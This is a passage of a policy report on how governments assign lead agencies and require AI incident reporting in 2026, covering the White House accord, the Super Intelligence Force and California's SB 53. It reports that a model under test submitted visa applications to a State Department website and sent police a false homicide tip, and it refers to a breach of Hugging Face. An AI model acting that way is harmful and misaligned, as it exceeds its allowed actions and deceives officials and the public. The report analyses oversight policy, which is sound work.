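A lead authority can also act quickly if it has the right power. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice, though it had been using the posts since May. The Irish record suggests that naming a lead agency settles who must act, but that the lead also needs an emergency power and other authorities need a way to act if the lead doesn't.

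### Lead agencies for American cyberattacks

In 2016 a presidential directive divided the US government's response to major cyberattacks into three tasks and named a lead for each. The Justice Department, working mainly through the FBI, pursues the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

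The arrangement faced a serious test in December 2020. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which many federal agencies used. On December 13, the day the compromise became public, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed a joint group within days.

CISA could act that quickly because Congress had already given the department power to issue emergency orders to civilian agencies. It has no such power over private companies, which received only advice. The lead agencies didn't help detect the attack either. FireEye, a private security company, found the malicious updates, which had been going out since March. GAO later praised the joint group for bringing agencies together in one place but found that they often had difficulty sharing information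 and did so slowly.

### Washington's response in autumn 2026

The federal government took a different approach to AI agents, starting with promises from developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have four layers of control:

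- controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord's last two layers, like the audits in California's vetoed bill, could have helped before the Hugging Face breach by giving OpenAI's board a way to bypass the team that dismissed an alert. But the accord creates no regulatory duty, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The commitments could still be turned into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting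 responsibility.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Basu describes as an instruction to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The accord signed alongside it contains the safety commitments.

An earlier order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), had done more to assign work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, the body responsible for each, and the lead agency where several share a task. For example, agencies had until July 2 to prioritise the security of defence and national security systems. Orders of this kind can bind federal agencies, but they don't by themselves require a private developer to report anything.

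### The demand for immediate disclosure

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as the force's heads. Its leaders also include Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

Its first case arrived within a week. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that nobody had broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

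Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the May application went unrecognised for about four months. The company then took up to about two weeks to tell the department. No one was hurt, so California's law probably didn't require a report. The rule suggested earlier would also have missed the applications, because it was limited to break-ins and the model used a form open to anyone. To cover this case, the rule would have to include false submissions to outside organisations.

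The Force responded on October 9 by telling the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this "is not optional" (full statement in Curi and colleagues). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over AI companies.

The statement uses mandatory language, but its legal basis is weak. It cites no statute and mentions only a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the September accord. It doesn't define an incident or set a deadline in hours. Curi and colleagues note that it also leaves unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report. Until Congress or an agency with legal authority adds those details, developers have strong political reasons to comply but no clear legal duty.

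| Federal step in 2026 | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Better protection of government systems, with deadlines | Federal agencies |
| Executive order, September 29 | New official terminology | Federal agencies |
| Accord, September 29 | Four layers of controls | Nobody legally, though six companies signed |
| Force's statement, October 9 | Immediate disclosure and repair | All AI companies, in the officials' view, but with no statute cited |
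| Reporting system, assigned in October | Early warnings from developers | Still in preparation |

The accord could still gain some legal force. The FTC has often accused companies of deception for breaking public promises, as it did with Facebook over privacy. A developer that publicly committed to outside audits and never arranged them might face a similar charge, but this remedy would be slow and would depend on what the company had told the public.

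### Who would receive the reports

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

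Stan reports that Clayton chairs the Force and Michael is its vice chair. Michael will build the system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Assigning the job to a named official is an improvement on July, when OpenAI had no obvious federal office to call. But an office that only receives warnings cannot stop a model, and the fast responses in banking and transport depended on powers assigned in advance.

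The choice of officials also leaves an obvious gap. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the Force, and experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA will also receive mandatory reports from cyberattack victims once the delayed CIRCIA rule takes effect.

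Developers would then report to a Pentagon official's system and victims to CISA. In July the cause became clear only after OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence. If the two federal systems don't compare theirs automatically, the government could receive reports from both the developer and the victim in the next case without noticing that they match. A shared list of stolen credentials, server names and times would probably find most matches, and building one doesn't require Congress to move either agency.

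On November 12, the Force discussed reporting again. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but they announced no new rule.

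### Sharing information voluntarily

The United States has ten years of experience with protecting companies that share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. It also bars regulators from using the information companies share under the act to bring enforcement actions over their lawful activities. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Constantin reports that it was due to expire again in December 2026.

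Legal protection did not guarantee that companies would keep sharing. Under the act, CISA runs an automated system for sharing indicators, or signs of an attack. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, as participation declined. Companies share more readily when they get something useful back, and unexplained internet addresses may not be worth the trouble.

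Aviation has done better. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. NASA also removes the names before analysing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

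AI developers could not rely on anonymity as pilots do. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the details of an incident would often identify the company responsible. Protecting developers who report incidents would therefore require limits on how agencies could use the reports.

### Changing the laws on reporting

Several proposals would make reporting more reliable, each in a different way. California legislators may face less resistance to strengthening SB 53 now that OpenAI supports doing so. The most useful change would be to broaden the events that trigger a report. A shorter deadline would not have produced a report about Hugging Face or the visa applications if the law still required death or injury in most cases.

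SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers. A victim such as Hugging Face could file one, though in July it could not have named the model or developer.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), describes an early-warning system for dangerous abilities rather than harm. Developers and outside evaluators would tell a central coordinator when a model shows an ability that could threaten public safety. The coordinator would assess the evidence and pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. This suits a danger that a developer recognises before release, as with Mythos. It would have helped less with Hugging Face, because knowing that a model is able to hack isn't enough to detect an attack in progress.

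The rapid exchange between AI safety institutes that Just Security proposed starts later, once an incident has happened. Defenders could use both designs, the first to decide what to prepare for and the second to learn what has begun. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement can spread a warning quickly between competitors, but it gives regulators no right to see the warning.

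### What could go wrong with a single channel

A coordinator saves companies time, but every agency it serves then depends on it. In April 2025, the worldwide list of known software flaws, called CVE, nearly lost its funding. The nonprofit MITRE runs the list with money from CISA, and MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract just in time. A shutdown would have affected security teams in many countries that had no part in the decision.

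Suppose a coordinator passes a report to the right agency 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time. If the company instead sent the report to two agencies that could both act, and each recognised its importance only 85% of the time, both would miss it in 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of cases, provided their mistakes were independent. That is less than half the coordinator's failure rate. One form sent to several agencies at once would keep that advantage without making the company write twice. It would not help if the form left out the important fact, as Cruise's reports did.

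Legal protection has a similar drawback. If agencies cannot use a company's report as evidence, they may still prove the same facts from other sources. They can do this after an ordinary break-in, when the victim has records, but a developer may hold nearly all the evidence of what its model did during a test. Broad protection could then let a careless company escape punishment by reporting first. Aviation's limits are a better model because they protect prompt reports of unintentional mistakes but not of crimes. An AI version should also deny protection to a company that leaves out facts it knows. Without that condition, Cruise could have claimed protection.

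The largest risk may be replacing state laws with one federal system. States reached an outcome with Equifax before federal agencies did, and they were the first to act publicly over the Hugging Face breach. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been more reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A single national rule would spare companies conflicting demands, but if federal officials chose not to enforce it, no state could fill the gap with an AI law of its own.

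As a compromise, SB 53 lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules if the Office of Emergency Services decides that its reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that says it will follow the federal standard and then fails to do so still violates state law. National standards from the Force might qualify if they covered enough incidents. California could still punish a failure to report, but the federal standard need not require reports to the state, so state officials could have no way of knowing that a report was missing.
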